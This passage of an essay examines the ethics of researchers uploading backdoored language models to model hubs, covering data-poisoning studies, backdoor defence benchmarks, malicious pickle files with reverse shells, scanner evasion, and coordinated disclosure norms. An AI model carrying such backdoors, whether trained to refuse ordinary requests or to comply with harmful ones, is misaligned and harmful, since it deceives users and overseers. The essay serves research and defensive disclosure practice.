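Attackers and defenders also don't always face the same costs. Mada cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute which found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, almost regardless of its size. If an attacker slips such documents into web pages that a company trains on, the company pays for the training. A defender who wants to study the result has to train a model from scratch or get one from somebody who has. This is a much better reason to share a checkpoint than any that applies to a cheap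 adapter, but it only supports sharing it with people who study backdoors.

In *BACKDOORLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue for open release on grounds other than cost. They built a benchmark of eight attack methods and ran more than 200 experiments with it. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that releasing attack techniques could help people misuse them, but argue that defences will not become robust without rigorous benchmarking, so they make all their code and data public. They do not discuss model weights in the statement, but the project's Hugging Face page, *BackdoorLLM*, lists 25 models, with titles such as "Jailbreak_Llama2-70B_BadNets" that name the payload and the attack method.

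Their results support the argument better than the ethics statement does. They tested six defences on a Llama 2 model with backdoors that made it either refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking). A defence called CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from 84 percent to 0.09 percent. Against the jailbreaking backdoors, CleanGen left a success rate of 42 percent, and the other five defences left rates above 80 percent. A defender who had tested CleanGen only on their own refusal backdoors would have thought the problem solved. People who tell defenders to build their own test models overlook this risk. Two teams that each use private models also cannot compare their results.

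The same table appears to contain a mistake. Its success rates for jailbreaking without any defence average 96 percent, but the paper's main results put that average at 84 percent. The table's rates match, attack by attack, those reported elsewhere in the paper for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. If someone copied the wrong column, five of the six defences had almost no effect. Other researchers can check this with the published code and data, without a public checkpoint.

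### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate of the harm from a live upload multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = *D* × *u* × *q* × *L*

Here *D* is the number of downloads, *u* is the share of downloaders who don't know about the backdoor, *q* is the chance that an unaware downloader uses the model and triggers the backdoor, and *L* is the damage when that happens.

For PoisonGPT, *D*, the number of downloads, was about 40. Every other value here and in the table is invented for illustration. Suppose that half the downloaders were unaware, that one in 20 of those used the model in a way that led someone to ask about the moon landing, and that each false answer took ten dollars' worth of time to correct. The expected harm is then 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 10, or ten dollars, equivalent to one person getting one wrong answer. The table varies these assumptions to show which ones matter.

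| Case | Downloads | Share unaware | Chance of use and triggering | Damage per event | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, as assumed above | 40 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $10 | $10 |
| Everyone unaware, everyone triggers it | 40 | 1 | 1 | $10 | $400 |
| A thousand times the downloads | 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Payload inserts insecure code | 40 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
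| Reverse shell that opens on loading | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

The damage per event affects the estimate most. The two middle factors cannot exceed 1, and setting both to 1 raises the PoisonGPT estimate only from 10 to 400 dollars. Damage has no such limit, and a security hole can easily do 10,000 times as much as a wrong date. Downloads can vary almost as widely, but the researcher has full control over the payload and cannot control downloads after the upload.

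Even an obscure trigger can be set off by accident, because a model can learn a broader trigger than the one intended. Lelle trained a model to react to a reference to one RFC, a numbered document that describes an internet standard, and found that it reacted to references to any RFC. Mada avoided this by training his models on many examples that resembled the trigger but should not set it off, such as code from other operating systems. A researcher who has not tested for accidental triggering should not assume that the chance of triggering, *q*, is small.

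The formula also treats each download as one possible accident, but a single downloader may serve many people, so much of the expected harm can come from an unlikely event. If a school used PoisonGPT in a history tutor and 500 pupils asked about the moon, that one download would cause 5,000 dollars of harm, at ten dollars per pupil. A 1 percent chance of this happening would add 50 dollars to the estimate, five times the original figure.

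Cleaning up after an upload takes staff time even if nobody downloads the model. If staff at Hugging Face and EleutherAI spent a total of three hours on PoisonGPT, at 100 dollars an hour, that would cost 300 dollars, or 30 times the estimated harm to users. With a payload this mild, the people who clean up probably bear most of the cost.

### Download counts and surviving copies

The download count is a less reliable basis for estimating harm than it seems, because it measures requests. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a repository may hold many files, so the hub counts only requests for certain files to avoid counting one download several times. It counts them on its own servers and collects no information from the user. A single automated test that runs every night can therefore add to the count indefinitely.

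Some of those requests may not transfer a file. According to *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a thread on the hub's user forum, the count includes HEAD requests, which retrieve details about a file without downloading it. The thread also discusses all-time totals that fell from one day to the next. The count can be too low as well. A model can show zero downloads after people have fetched its weights if their programs skipped the file that the hub counts, according to an answer in another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. These are users' answers, not official statements, but they fit the hub's description of its method.

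People can also inflate download counts on purpose. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that copied the page of a real OpenAI model and installed software that steals passwords. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the figures almost certainly fake. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Because download counts may include bots or miss real users, a large count doesn't prove public carelessness, nor does a small one prove safety.

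A takedown stops new requests to the original repository, but copies and derived models remain. Nguyen and colleagues found that the 419 models built on flagged ones had 22,963 downloads. They also found 185 software packages from projects whose code refers to flagged models. Most were container images, which bundle a program with what it needs to run. Of the 24 models that other people had derived from one flagged sentiment classifier, only four had moved to the safer safetensors format, and most had not been scanned. A learned backdoor can also spread through copies, derived models and software packages.

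A backdoor may also survive changes people make to a copied model. Li and colleagues compressed their backdoored Llama 2 model to four-bit numbers, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware, and the refusal backdoors' average success rate fell only from 84 to about 82 percent. Further training on 100 clean examples reduced that rate to 38 percent but left the jailbreaking backdoors at about 84 percent. More training might have removed them, and the experiment covered only one model. Still, someone who compresses a demonstration model and uploads the result under a new name may well pass on a working backdoor without its warning.

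Anyone who kept a copy of the model can also upload it again after it is removed. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* describes criminals whose repository went offline in late December 2025 and who almost immediately set up a new one with the same underlying code. A researcher presumably would not do this, but cannot stop others from doing it. The estimate of downloads should therefore include downloads of later copies, though nobody can count these in advance.

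### Uploads that defenders cannot identify

Security companies scan hubs for malicious models, and much of what they find seems to come from other researchers. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads, excluding false alarms, all of which involved code that runs when a model is loaded. JFrog thought most were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, to show that they could run code on another machine. One opened the calculator on a Mac, a traditional way of proving this without doing damage. But about 20 percent of the models opened a reverse shell, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item on the findings.

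JFrog examined one of these, a model called goober2 from a new user named baller423. The model connected to an address belonging to KREONET, a South Korean research network, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were behind the model. This is weak evidence, since a criminal could have been using a hacked university computer.

Soon after the model disappeared, JFrog found the same payload in a model from an account called star23, now pointing to a commercial data centre. The model's card told people not to download it. Hugging Face had blocked another of star23's models after several users reported it as dangerous. JFrog took the reports as a sign that those users were victims. To find out what the operator wanted, JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake secrets and let it connect to the operator's server. The connection lasted a day and no commands arrived. JFrog still could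 not say whether the operator was an attacker or a careless academic.

JFrog called "refraining from publishing real working exploits or malicious code" a fundamental principle of security research, and said the uploader broke it when the code tried to reach a real address. On this view, good intentions do not excuse publishing a working payload. A researcher could have made the same point with an inert one.

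JFrog's own practice shows how hard the principle is to apply. The same post mentions m3e_biased, a model that JFrog's research team had uploaded to the hub from an account named MustEr. It got past the hub's malware scan and simulated running arbitrary code. Taken literally, the principle rules out this upload because the bypass worked. JFrog presumably meant to rule out only harmful payloads, which is sensible but not quite what it wrote. Another model from the MustEr account, vgg16_light, opened the Windows calculator. In 2025, while promoting its new scanner, JFrog criticised other scanners for rating that model as merely suspicious despite its "clear malicious intent".

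It is similarly unclear whether the two models that ReversingLabs found in 2025 were demonstrations or attacks. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, their creator had compressed the files in an unusual format, which probably explains why the hub's scanner missed them. The format also prevented the standard loading function from opening them, so an ordinary user was unlikely to set them off. The model that ReversingLabs examined looked like a proof of concept for a new way to evade scanners. Yet both files contained a working reverse shell with a fixed address, and heise online's report attributes them to malicious actors.

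There are already too many warnings, and each harmless test adds to them. JFrog calculated that more than 96 percent of the models marked unsafe because of their pickle files were false alarms, and that the "suspicious" label appeared on more than 28,000 models, so users had learned to ignore it. JFrog sells a competing scanner, and these are its own figures. If they are roughly right, fewer than four in 100 of the unsafe warnings concern a genuine payload. If most of those payloads come from researchers, as JFrog found in 2024, fewer than two in 100 lead to an attacker. This estimate is only an illustration, because it combines findings from different years and samples.

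Analysts who investigate every warning will spend most of their time on test files and demonstrations that just open a calculator, but if they ignore the warnings, they will eventually miss a real attack. A notice on the model card helps only if the analyst can confirm who wrote it. The star23 model card also carried a warning, yet the model file opened a reverse shell.

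## Coordinated disclosure when there may be nothing to patch

A hub could tell a researcher's test file from a criminal's if the researcher had contacted the hub first. Software security has a procedure for this called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay. This works well when someone can fix the flaw, but it is often unclear what would fix behaviour learned in a model's weights, or who should fix it.

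### How coordinated disclosure works

The researcher privately reports the problem to the company or open-source project responsible for the software, with enough detail to reproduce it. The recipient acknowledges the report, checks it and writes a fix, sometimes with the researcher's help. The two sides agree on a publication date. On that date, they describe the flaw, usually under a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and advise anyone still exposed.

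Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* apply these steps to open-source software used in AI. Only the reporter, the maintainers contacted and the site's administrators can see a new report. Huntr invites the maintainer to confirm the flaw, and its staff judge the report within 45 days if the maintainer doesn't respond. The report is due for publication 90 days after filing, although a maintainer can ask for more time.

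ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard that Lent and colleagues cite for the procedure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories but does not set a number of days before disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and vendors, has long published vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists.

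Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the release so that users have time to install the patch. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor can deliver one within another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

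The deadline exists because vendors used to take too long. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. A long delay is risky because the researcher and the vendor can't be sure that nobody else knows about the flaw. Google (2015) argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so capable attackers often already know about a serious one. Honest researchers also find the same flaws as each other. When Digregorio and colleagues reported a weakness in Keras, a popular library for building and loading models, a JFrog researcher had independently reported part of it.

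Project Zero rarely has to publish an unpatched flaw. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch. The deadline is probably a large part of the reason, but Google's name may also help. The team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, and a doctoral student who sets a 90-day deadline may not get the same response.

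### The case for publishing at once

The rival position is full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw immediately. Its supporters argue that the people at risk have a right to know, that secrecy lets vendors delay, and that attackers may already know. Project Zero's experience supports the point about delay, and the point about attackers is at least plausible. Users who know about a flaw can also switch off the affected feature without waiting for the vendor.

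Attackers also read what researchers publish. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report from the security company Rapid7 as evidence that defenders need researchers to share findings quickly. The report found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws less than a day after disclosure. I think this is a better argument for having a patch ready first, since defenders can do very little in that time without one.

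Full disclosure is easier to defend when nobody can make a patch. Lent and colleagues retell a hypothetical case from Kohno and colleagues, in which researchers find a flaw in a medical device implanted in many patients after its maker has gone out of business. Publishing would tell the patients the truth about their own bodies but wouldn't get the device repaired, while silence would preserve their peace of mind. Backdoored weights may also be impossible to repair, but a user can usually replace one model with another fairly easily, as Lent and colleagues note. Disclosure therefore helps model users more than it would help the patients.

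Project Zero's unpatched disclosures, though, are a poor precedent for a live upload. The team argues that these disclosures barely help attackers because it typically publishes only one part of a multi-part attack, and building the rest takes substantial work. A backdoored checkpoint with a harmful payload is already a complete attack. Project Zero also publishes its findings as reports and test code on a site where readers know what they are looking at, while a model hub delivers the checkpoint to any program that requests it by name.

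### Four kinds of finding

A demonstration with a backdoored model may reveal any of four things. The right people to tell and the reason for any delay differ for each.

| What the demonstration reveals | Whom to tell | What they can do | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a hub's accounts or checks | The hub, and services that offer its models | Change the rule or repair the check | Yes, up to a deadline |
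| A flaw in loading software | The maintainers, then the makers of scanners | Release a corrected version and detect attacks | Yes, with extra time for users to update |
| One specific malicious repository | The hub, any organisation it impersonates, and known users | Disable it, warn people and look for copies | No |
| The general fact that weights can hide behaviour | The public, and the makers of any defence it defeats | Test models better and choose sources with more care | Hardly at all |

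The name reuse that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated is a good example of a flaw in a hub's accounts or checks. A hub can stop strangers from registering the names of deleted accounts, and a cloud service can check whether the models it offers still have their original owners. Delaying publication gives both time to act before attackers learn which names to register. A misspelled account name like PoisonGPT's is different. A researcher can still ask the hub for a better rule, but attackers have used lookalike names for years, so there is no reason to keep the problem secret.

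When the flaw is in loading software, the maintainers can release a corrected version, but that protects only those who install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier's fix and its inclusion in the products people use. Download figures from Digregorio and colleagues suggest that Keras users can be slow to update. In the three weeks after a version with important security fixes came out, it was the most downloaded version, but two versions from 2023 still had about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. An extra 30 days before publication mainly helps people who update promptly.

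When the problem is **one specific malicious repository**, a delay only exposes more people. The hub can disable the repository, which reportedly took no more than two days for the poisoned dataset, so it doesn't need three months to write a patch. Even Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws under attack would be too long, because it includes time to write and test a fix.

Researchers have published many times that a model's weights can hide behaviour, so delaying another paper about this general fact would protect nobody. No company can release a patch for neural networks in general. But if a new backdoor defeats a particular detector, the detector's developers should hear about it before publication, because they can study the failure and perhaps correct it.

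One demonstration can raise several issues that need different disclosure. PoisonGPT involved a lookalike account, a malicious repository and a general point about model editing. There was no need to delay publishing the general point, but Hugging Face should have been told about the repository before the upload.

Once a backdoored model is live, secrecy also puts users at risk instead of protecting them. A software flaw exists before a researcher finds it, and keeping it secret for 90 days makes it harder for attackers to exploit while the vendor works on a fix. But a researcher who uploads a model without disclosing its backdoor creates the danger, and 90 days of silence keeps the warning from the people downloading it. Any private discussion should therefore happen before the upload.

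### What researchers in language security report

Few researchers who attack language models report warning anyone. Lent and colleagues examined 80 papers from 2019 to 2024, which they found by searching a large archive of language-technology research for terms such as "backdoor" and "adversarial". Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics at all, and none reported coordinated disclosure. 36 percent had no usable code, including those with broken links or empty repositories.

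Some teams may have disclosed their findings without declaring it in their papers. Lent and colleagues checked the likely sections and footnotes of each paper, then searched for words such as "contact" and "company", and recorded a "no" if they found nothing. A team that emailed a vendor but didn't mention it would count the same as a team that told nobody. Many of the papers also attacked small models the researchers had trained themselves, or older public models such as BERT, where it is less obvious who needed to know. Still, researchers who did warn vendors could have said so in one sentence, and readers could then have judged whether the warning was adequate.

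The missing code also matters because, as Lent and colleagues point out, attackers will find time to rebuild a published attack, while defenders are busy with other work. A paper that gives the vendor no warning and the defenders no code may help attackers more than anyone else.

Some of the reluctance is understandable. Lent and colleagues explain that a problem may be part of how a model works, or that fixing it may require prohibitively expensive retraining. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but this didn't change the models other people had already trained on it. Each provider had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk, and could do that only after hearing about the problem.

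Disclosure is also harder for open models, because the organisation that hosts one may no longer maintain it. Researchers are expected to test an attack on as many models as they can, and a team that tests thirty can't easily hold thirty private conversations. But testing one backdoor on all of them usually doesn't produce thirty separate findings. If the attack shows only that weights can hide behaviour, the team has no vendor-specific flaw to report. If it defeats one scanner, the makers of that scanner are the people to contact.

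Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say in their paper that they did. For open models, they advise making a best effort to reach the provider or the hosting platform. If a small group made the model, they suggest emailing the authors listed on its paper or opening an issue on its GitHub or Hugging Face page.

Posting the details in an issue, as suggested, may amount to publishing them, because issues are often visible to everyone. This helps when a repository is malicious, since the next visitor may see the warning. When software has an unfixed flaw, however, a public issue gives attackers the information before a fix is available, so the researcher should find a private channel. The figure of 60 to 90 days also suits some findings better than others. A maintainer may well need that long to correct a library, but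 adding a warning to a model card takes much less time.

If there is no obvious recipient for a disclosure, or if attackers are likely to use the information, a researcher can go to a computer emergency response team or another trusted group. Lent and colleagues describe these teams as a response to cases where it is unclear how to coordinate in the ordinary way. These teams can't patch a model's weights, but they may know which organisations use the model.

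### The Milan disclosures

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano set one of the best examples of how to handle an upload. They found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, a library Hugging Face introduced for sharing a simpler kind of machine-learning model. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code when a user loaded it, sometimes despite settings meant to prevent this. The researchers reported all six privately and withheld the details an attacker would need until a date they had agreed with the maintainers and security teams.

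The exchanges over Keras show why one report may not be enough. The researchers' first exploit made the library treat a system command as a layer of the model, so the maintainers limited which modules a file could use. The researchers got past that limit with the library's own functions, and the maintainers added further checks.

Their third Keras report concerned an older file format, for which the library silently ignored its protective setting, `safe_mode`. Google's open-source security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said that users should not rely on `safe_mode` for that level of protection, but added that it did not speak for the Keras developers. The researchers contacted the developers privately on GitHub, and the developers fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

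Project Zero's rules allow the team to publish the details of a flaw if the vendor refuses to patch it, because the team then treats the report as an ordinary bug. This discourages vendors from dismissing reports carelessly. In the Keras case, however, publishing after the first refusal would have exposed users to a flaw that someone else was willing to fix. A researcher who is told there is nothing to patch should at least check whether the person answering is responsible for the software.

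Hugging Face became involved only several weeks after the flaws had become public, when the researchers wanted to know whether its scanners would recognise the exploits. They asked before uploading any malicious files. Hugging Face replied that "we grant you permission to upload your models", provided the purpose was security research, and asked to hear about anything interesting. The researchers later sent the full draft of their paper to Google, Keras, Hugging Face and Skops before circulating it more widely.

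The order of these steps is the most useful part of the example. The maintainers had fixed the software, and the hub had been notified, before anyone could download an exploit from it. Nothing suggests that this notice spoiled the test. The scanners ran as usual, and the researchers found serious gaps in them.

Those gaps also show that disclosure can improve scanners as well as produce patches. After the first Keras flaw became public, Protect AI added new threat definitions to its scanner, and Hugging Face cited the flaw as an example when announcing them. That scanner then detected the researchers' exploit, while JFrog's missed it. The two exploits that the hub labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format. The Skops maintainers had patched the library, but people using an old version were still exposed. Telling the scanning companies during the private disclosure period might have given them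 time to add support for the format before the details became public.

Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras had corrected another loading problem in January 2025 without an advisory or a CVE number. Someone had reported it through Huntr almost a year earlier, and the report appears to have been rejected. Users of the old version had no particular reason to update, and scanning companies had no CVE entry to respond to.

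The Milan procedure only partly fits a backdoor learned in a model's weights. All six flaws were in software with active maintainers, and no patch equivalent to Keras 3.11.3 exists for a model trained to give false answers about the moon. But asking the hub for permission works for any kind of upload. The short permission the researchers quote sets no conditions on labels, payloads or how long the files may stay online. A researcher who uploads a backdoored model should propose these conditions, because a hub employee answering an email may not think of them.

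### The argument that disclosure norms do not apply

Some researchers conclude that they need not notify anyone if there is nothing to fix. The clearest statement of this view is in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), a study of model identification, not backdoors. Bruckner asked 165 commercially served models trivial questions, such as naming a random number, and used the pattern of answers to identify them. One vendor's supposedly in-house model gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of another developer's open model. Bruckner argues that publishing such results enables no attack and that "there is no exploit to patch", so the norms of coordinated disclosure do not apply. He ran no process for notifying companies before publication.

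He has a point about the usual software security norms. A 90-day embargo would have achieved little, and his raw data let anyone check or dispute the results. He also lists innocent explanations and offers to include corrections in later versions. But advance notice is still useful here, even with no flaw to repair, because a company might have found an innocent explanation in its own records within a week. Readers could then have seen the accusation and the answer together.

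Bruckner's argument is weaker for backdoored models because it depends on there being nothing to patch and on disclosure enabling no attack. It may be true that nobody can patch the general ability of weights to hide behaviour, but uploading a working example does enable an attack unless the payload is inert. Even then, some people may run the model without knowing what it is. His reasoning could justify publishing a paper on backdoors without an embargo, but not putting the model on a hub without telling its operators.

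Schwarz (2025) made the opposite choice in *Unvalidated Trust*, whose findings were also about model behaviour. He described 41 patterns in which a language model treats something it has inferred or decoded as if the user had authorised it, and he tested many of them on commercial models. Model providers generally don't class such behaviour as a security flaw in their systems, so he used their channels for model or safety feedback. He sent affected providers the prompts, the responses and a description of each mechanism. He left the riskiest details out of the public version and reserved the full transcripts for those providers and peer reviewers.

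That example shows that a researcher can notify providers about behaviour that has no simple patch, but not that the providers made their models safer as a result. The benefit of notice is clearer for a live backdoored model, because the hub can act on the file without changing how neural networks work.

The hub could use advance notice for monitoring, labelling and takedown. If the researcher supplies the repository's name and the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies its exact contents, staff can look for identical copies elsewhere on the hub. The hash won't match a copy that someone has compressed or trained further, so the trigger is worth including too. Staff can also check that the warning is clear and tell scanning companies which test file to expect. If the file starts to spread or the researcher stops answering emails, staff who already know the trigger and payload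 can remove the file without an investigation. None of this takes 90 days, and a week or two may be enough.

Advance notice could ruin a test of the hub's own moderators, who would look for a poisoned model if they knew one was coming. To avoid this, the researcher can ask someone senior at the hub to approve the test without telling the moderators, much as an employer approves a phishing exercise. If the hub refuses, the test does not go ahead on its servers.

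A more serious objection is that a hub may use the notice to bury an embarrassing result. Deadlines are meant to prevent this, because a researcher can tell the hub that the paper will appear on a certain date whatever the hub decides. But if the hub has not replied after 90 days, the researcher is entitled only to describe the problem in public, not to upload a backdoored model. Publishing the finding and uploading the model are easy to confuse because, with PoisonGPT, the model and the announcement were part of the same campaign.

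### Telling everyone a flaw affects

Coordinated disclosure usually involves one vendor, but a poisoned model may affect a hub, the model's original developer, cloud services that offer copies, people who built new models from it, and companies that use those models in products. Two proposals would extend coordinated disclosure to AI.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for disclosing flaws, including those that are not security vulnerabilities. It relies on extended model cards and on an independent panel that would rule on disputed reports. The panel would help with backdoors because a developer and a researcher may disagree about whether strange behaviour is a flaw, and the model card would give them a description to compare the behaviour against. For example, a recipe assistant that prints a test marker is faulty if its card describes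 an ordinary assistant, but works as intended if its card describes a backdoor demonstration.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) focus on how reports reach people. They call for standard reports on AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers acting in good faith, and shared infrastructure to distribute each report to the many parties it may affect. With that infrastructure, a researcher could send one report and let a coordinator work out who needs it, instead of having thirty separate conversations.

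Project Zero's experience suggests some caution about sharing reports widely. It normally refuses to share its own with third parties, even those the flaw affects, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A report sent to everyone who uses a popular model would reach many people, some of whom might be attackers.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero's compromise has been to announce that a report exists without describing the flaw. Willis explains that within about a week of contacting a vendor, the team names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Its *Reporting Transparency* page has one line for each flaw. Companies that depend on the product then know that a fix is coming and can ask about it, while attackers learn very little. This would suit a flaw in a loading library that many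 products include, but not a poisoned repository, because an alert would be useful only if people learned from it which repository to stop using.

Practical adoption has been limited and uneven. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes an exercise at a hacking conference in August 2024 in which participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the institute's safety programme decided which findings called for changes to the model's documentation. This is encouraging for backdoors, because correcting the documentation is often the only repair available. Huntr offers researchers a private disclosure process with deadlines, but its guidelines exclude flaws that are not in code. A researcher reporting a backdoor in a model's weights would therefore have to contact the hub directly, and the hub's response depends largely on its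 own content rules.

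## What hubs and code hosts allow, restrict and remove

Hugging Face's rules are in its Terms of Service, a contract that every user accepts, and its Content Policy, which lists the material the company restricts and the steps it can take against it. The clauses closest to backdoored models concern malware and misleading content, so a researcher has to work out how they apply to learned behaviour stored in a model's weights.

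Hugging Face's rules seem not to have changed since Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company. DW quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as promising that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". The Content Policy is still dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' policies, began tracking the document in May and had recorded no change by its latest capture on 21 October 2026. A revision would take effect ten days after Hugging Face posted it, according to ConductAtlas' *Policy changes effective after ten days* (2026), so a demonstration that complies on the day of the upload could break the rules two weeks later.

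### What the rules prohibit

The most relevant clause, which ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* reproduces, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as malware, trojans and viruses. A model file that opens a reverse shell when loaded plainly breaks this rule, regardless of its author's purpose.

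The rule less clearly covers a file that only opens the calculator, because the hidden code is unwanted but does no damage. JFrog considered only 10 of the roughly 100 models it reported in 2024 "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg (2024) reposted. The clause does not define "malicious", so the uploaders of the others could have argued that they had not broken it. A researcher who offered rewards for likes to make a demonstration look popular could not make that argument, because the clause also prohibits such rewards.

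Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) include a broader rule on deception, under which content "must not be misleading or unlawful". A backdoored model is clearly misleading if its card describes an ordinary one. If there is no card, the uploader has made no false statement, but a familiar title such as "gpt-j-6B" still leads people to expect the original model. The terms also require accurate account details, and anyone who opens an account for an organisation declares that they have authority to act for it.

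Hugging Face has treated impersonation as a separate offence. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a company co-founder took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice, partly because the terms of use prohibited impersonation without consent. 404 Media found similar models of Joe Biden still online. The case involved imitating a person, but an account name one letter away from a research group's is an even clearer case of impersonation.

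Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content that fits none of its categories as machine learning develops. The clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, calls consent "a core value". Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), published less than a month before PoisonGPT made the news, explains that the company wanted to address users' consent to what they see and people's consent to how others represent their identities. The principle of consent counts against hidden demonstrations even when the payload is mild.

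### Whether a learned backdoor is "malicious code"

Read narrowly, "code" means instructions a computer carries out. The weights in a safetensors file are only numbers, so on this reading a learned backdoor isn't malicious code, however dangerous the model's answers are. Researchers sometimes call backdoored models "trojans", but the policy's example almost certainly refers to ordinary malware.

The word "generate" allows a wider reading, which covers a coding model that writes a working virus when triggered, even though the model's own file is clean. A model that leaves a security hole in an otherwise useful program is a harder case, because a flawed line of code is not itself malware. But the model's author has arguably designed it to help someone gain unauthorised access, which the other half of the clause prohibits. A recipe assistant that leaves nuts out of its allergy warnings could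 kill someone, but neither half of the clause covers it.

This gap does little to protect uploaders, because the terms also let Hugging Face remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. ConductAtlas found that clause still in force in May 2026.

Hugging Face had already disabled a model over its learned behaviour a year before PoisonGPT. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan. He had trained GPT-J-6B, the model that Mithril Security later edited, on several years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He let bots running the model post on the board without telling its users, and he put the weights on Hugging Face. The company first switched off the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser, and later disabled downloads as well.

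GPT-4chan had no backdoor. It was offensive without any trigger, and its name and card made that clear. But its file contained no malicious code either. People objected to what the model wrote and what its author had done with it, and it was taken offline despite its honest label. A researcher therefore can't assume that passing the file scanners and having an accurate card will keep a model online.

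Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists what the company considers when judging a model or dataset: its origin, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. Backdoored demonstrations all have much the same origin, since someone poisoned each one on purpose, so how the researcher handles the model is likely to matter most. This includes how they label it, which payload they choose, and how they respond to questions.

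Neither the clause on malicious code nor the rule against misleading content makes an exception for security research. Researchers depend on Hugging Face's tolerance or on individual permission, such as the email in which the company allowed the Milan team to upload its exploits. Labelled research can stay on the hub, as the BackdoorLLM project's 25 models have with the attack named in each title, but their presence doesn't establish whether anyone there approved them.

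Hubs have a reasonable case for leaving the exemption unwritten. If it were written down, criminals would copy the qualifying words onto their model cards, much as the star23 account put a warning on a file that opened a reverse shell. Case-by-case permission also lets staff ask about the payload and refuse a bad plan. But this approach favours people who know whom to email, and a well-known security company may get an answer when a student does not. Staff can also change their minds, and a researcher who relied on their silence has no agreement to point to. A short written rule could require prior notice, a warning in the repository's name and an inert payload. A criminal is unlikely to meet all three conditions, because giving notice would identify the file to the hub's staff.

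### Reports, warnings and disabling

A user who finds a suspicious model on Hugging Face can report its repository by choosing a reason and writing a description. The reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, and "other", with no category for security problems such as backdoors. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that submitting the form opens a public discussion on the repository. Reports about individual comments go to the company's moderators instead. According to the 2023 announcement, repository reports are public because the company wants users and authors to resolve conflicts together and intervenes "only when necessary".

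That approach suits arguments about a biased dataset better than it suits malware, because an attacker can read a public report and learn that somebody has noticed. A researcher running a hidden demonstration would learn the same thing and could no longer claim that nobody knew. According to ConductAtlas, the reports are also community content covered by the policy, so reporters have to be careful about what they write.

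Automatic scanning adds a warning but often leaves the file in place. Nguyen and colleagues could study thousands of flagged models because the hub had not removed them. JFrog found that many warnings were false alarms, so automatic removal would take down many harmless models. But while a flagged file stays up, programs can keep downloading it.

A scan also covers only what is in the repository. The fake OpenAI model that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 fetched its instructions from an outside website, so its operators could change the payload without touching the repository (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). An honest demonstration has the same problem if its file fetches a payload from a server, because the researcher, or someone who takes over the server, can replace the payload after the hub has agreed to host the file.

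After reviewing a report, staff can choose from several measures, which ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes from the policy. They can:

- ask the uploader to cooperate or change the content
- remove it from the hub's rankings
- tag it as "Not for All Audiences"
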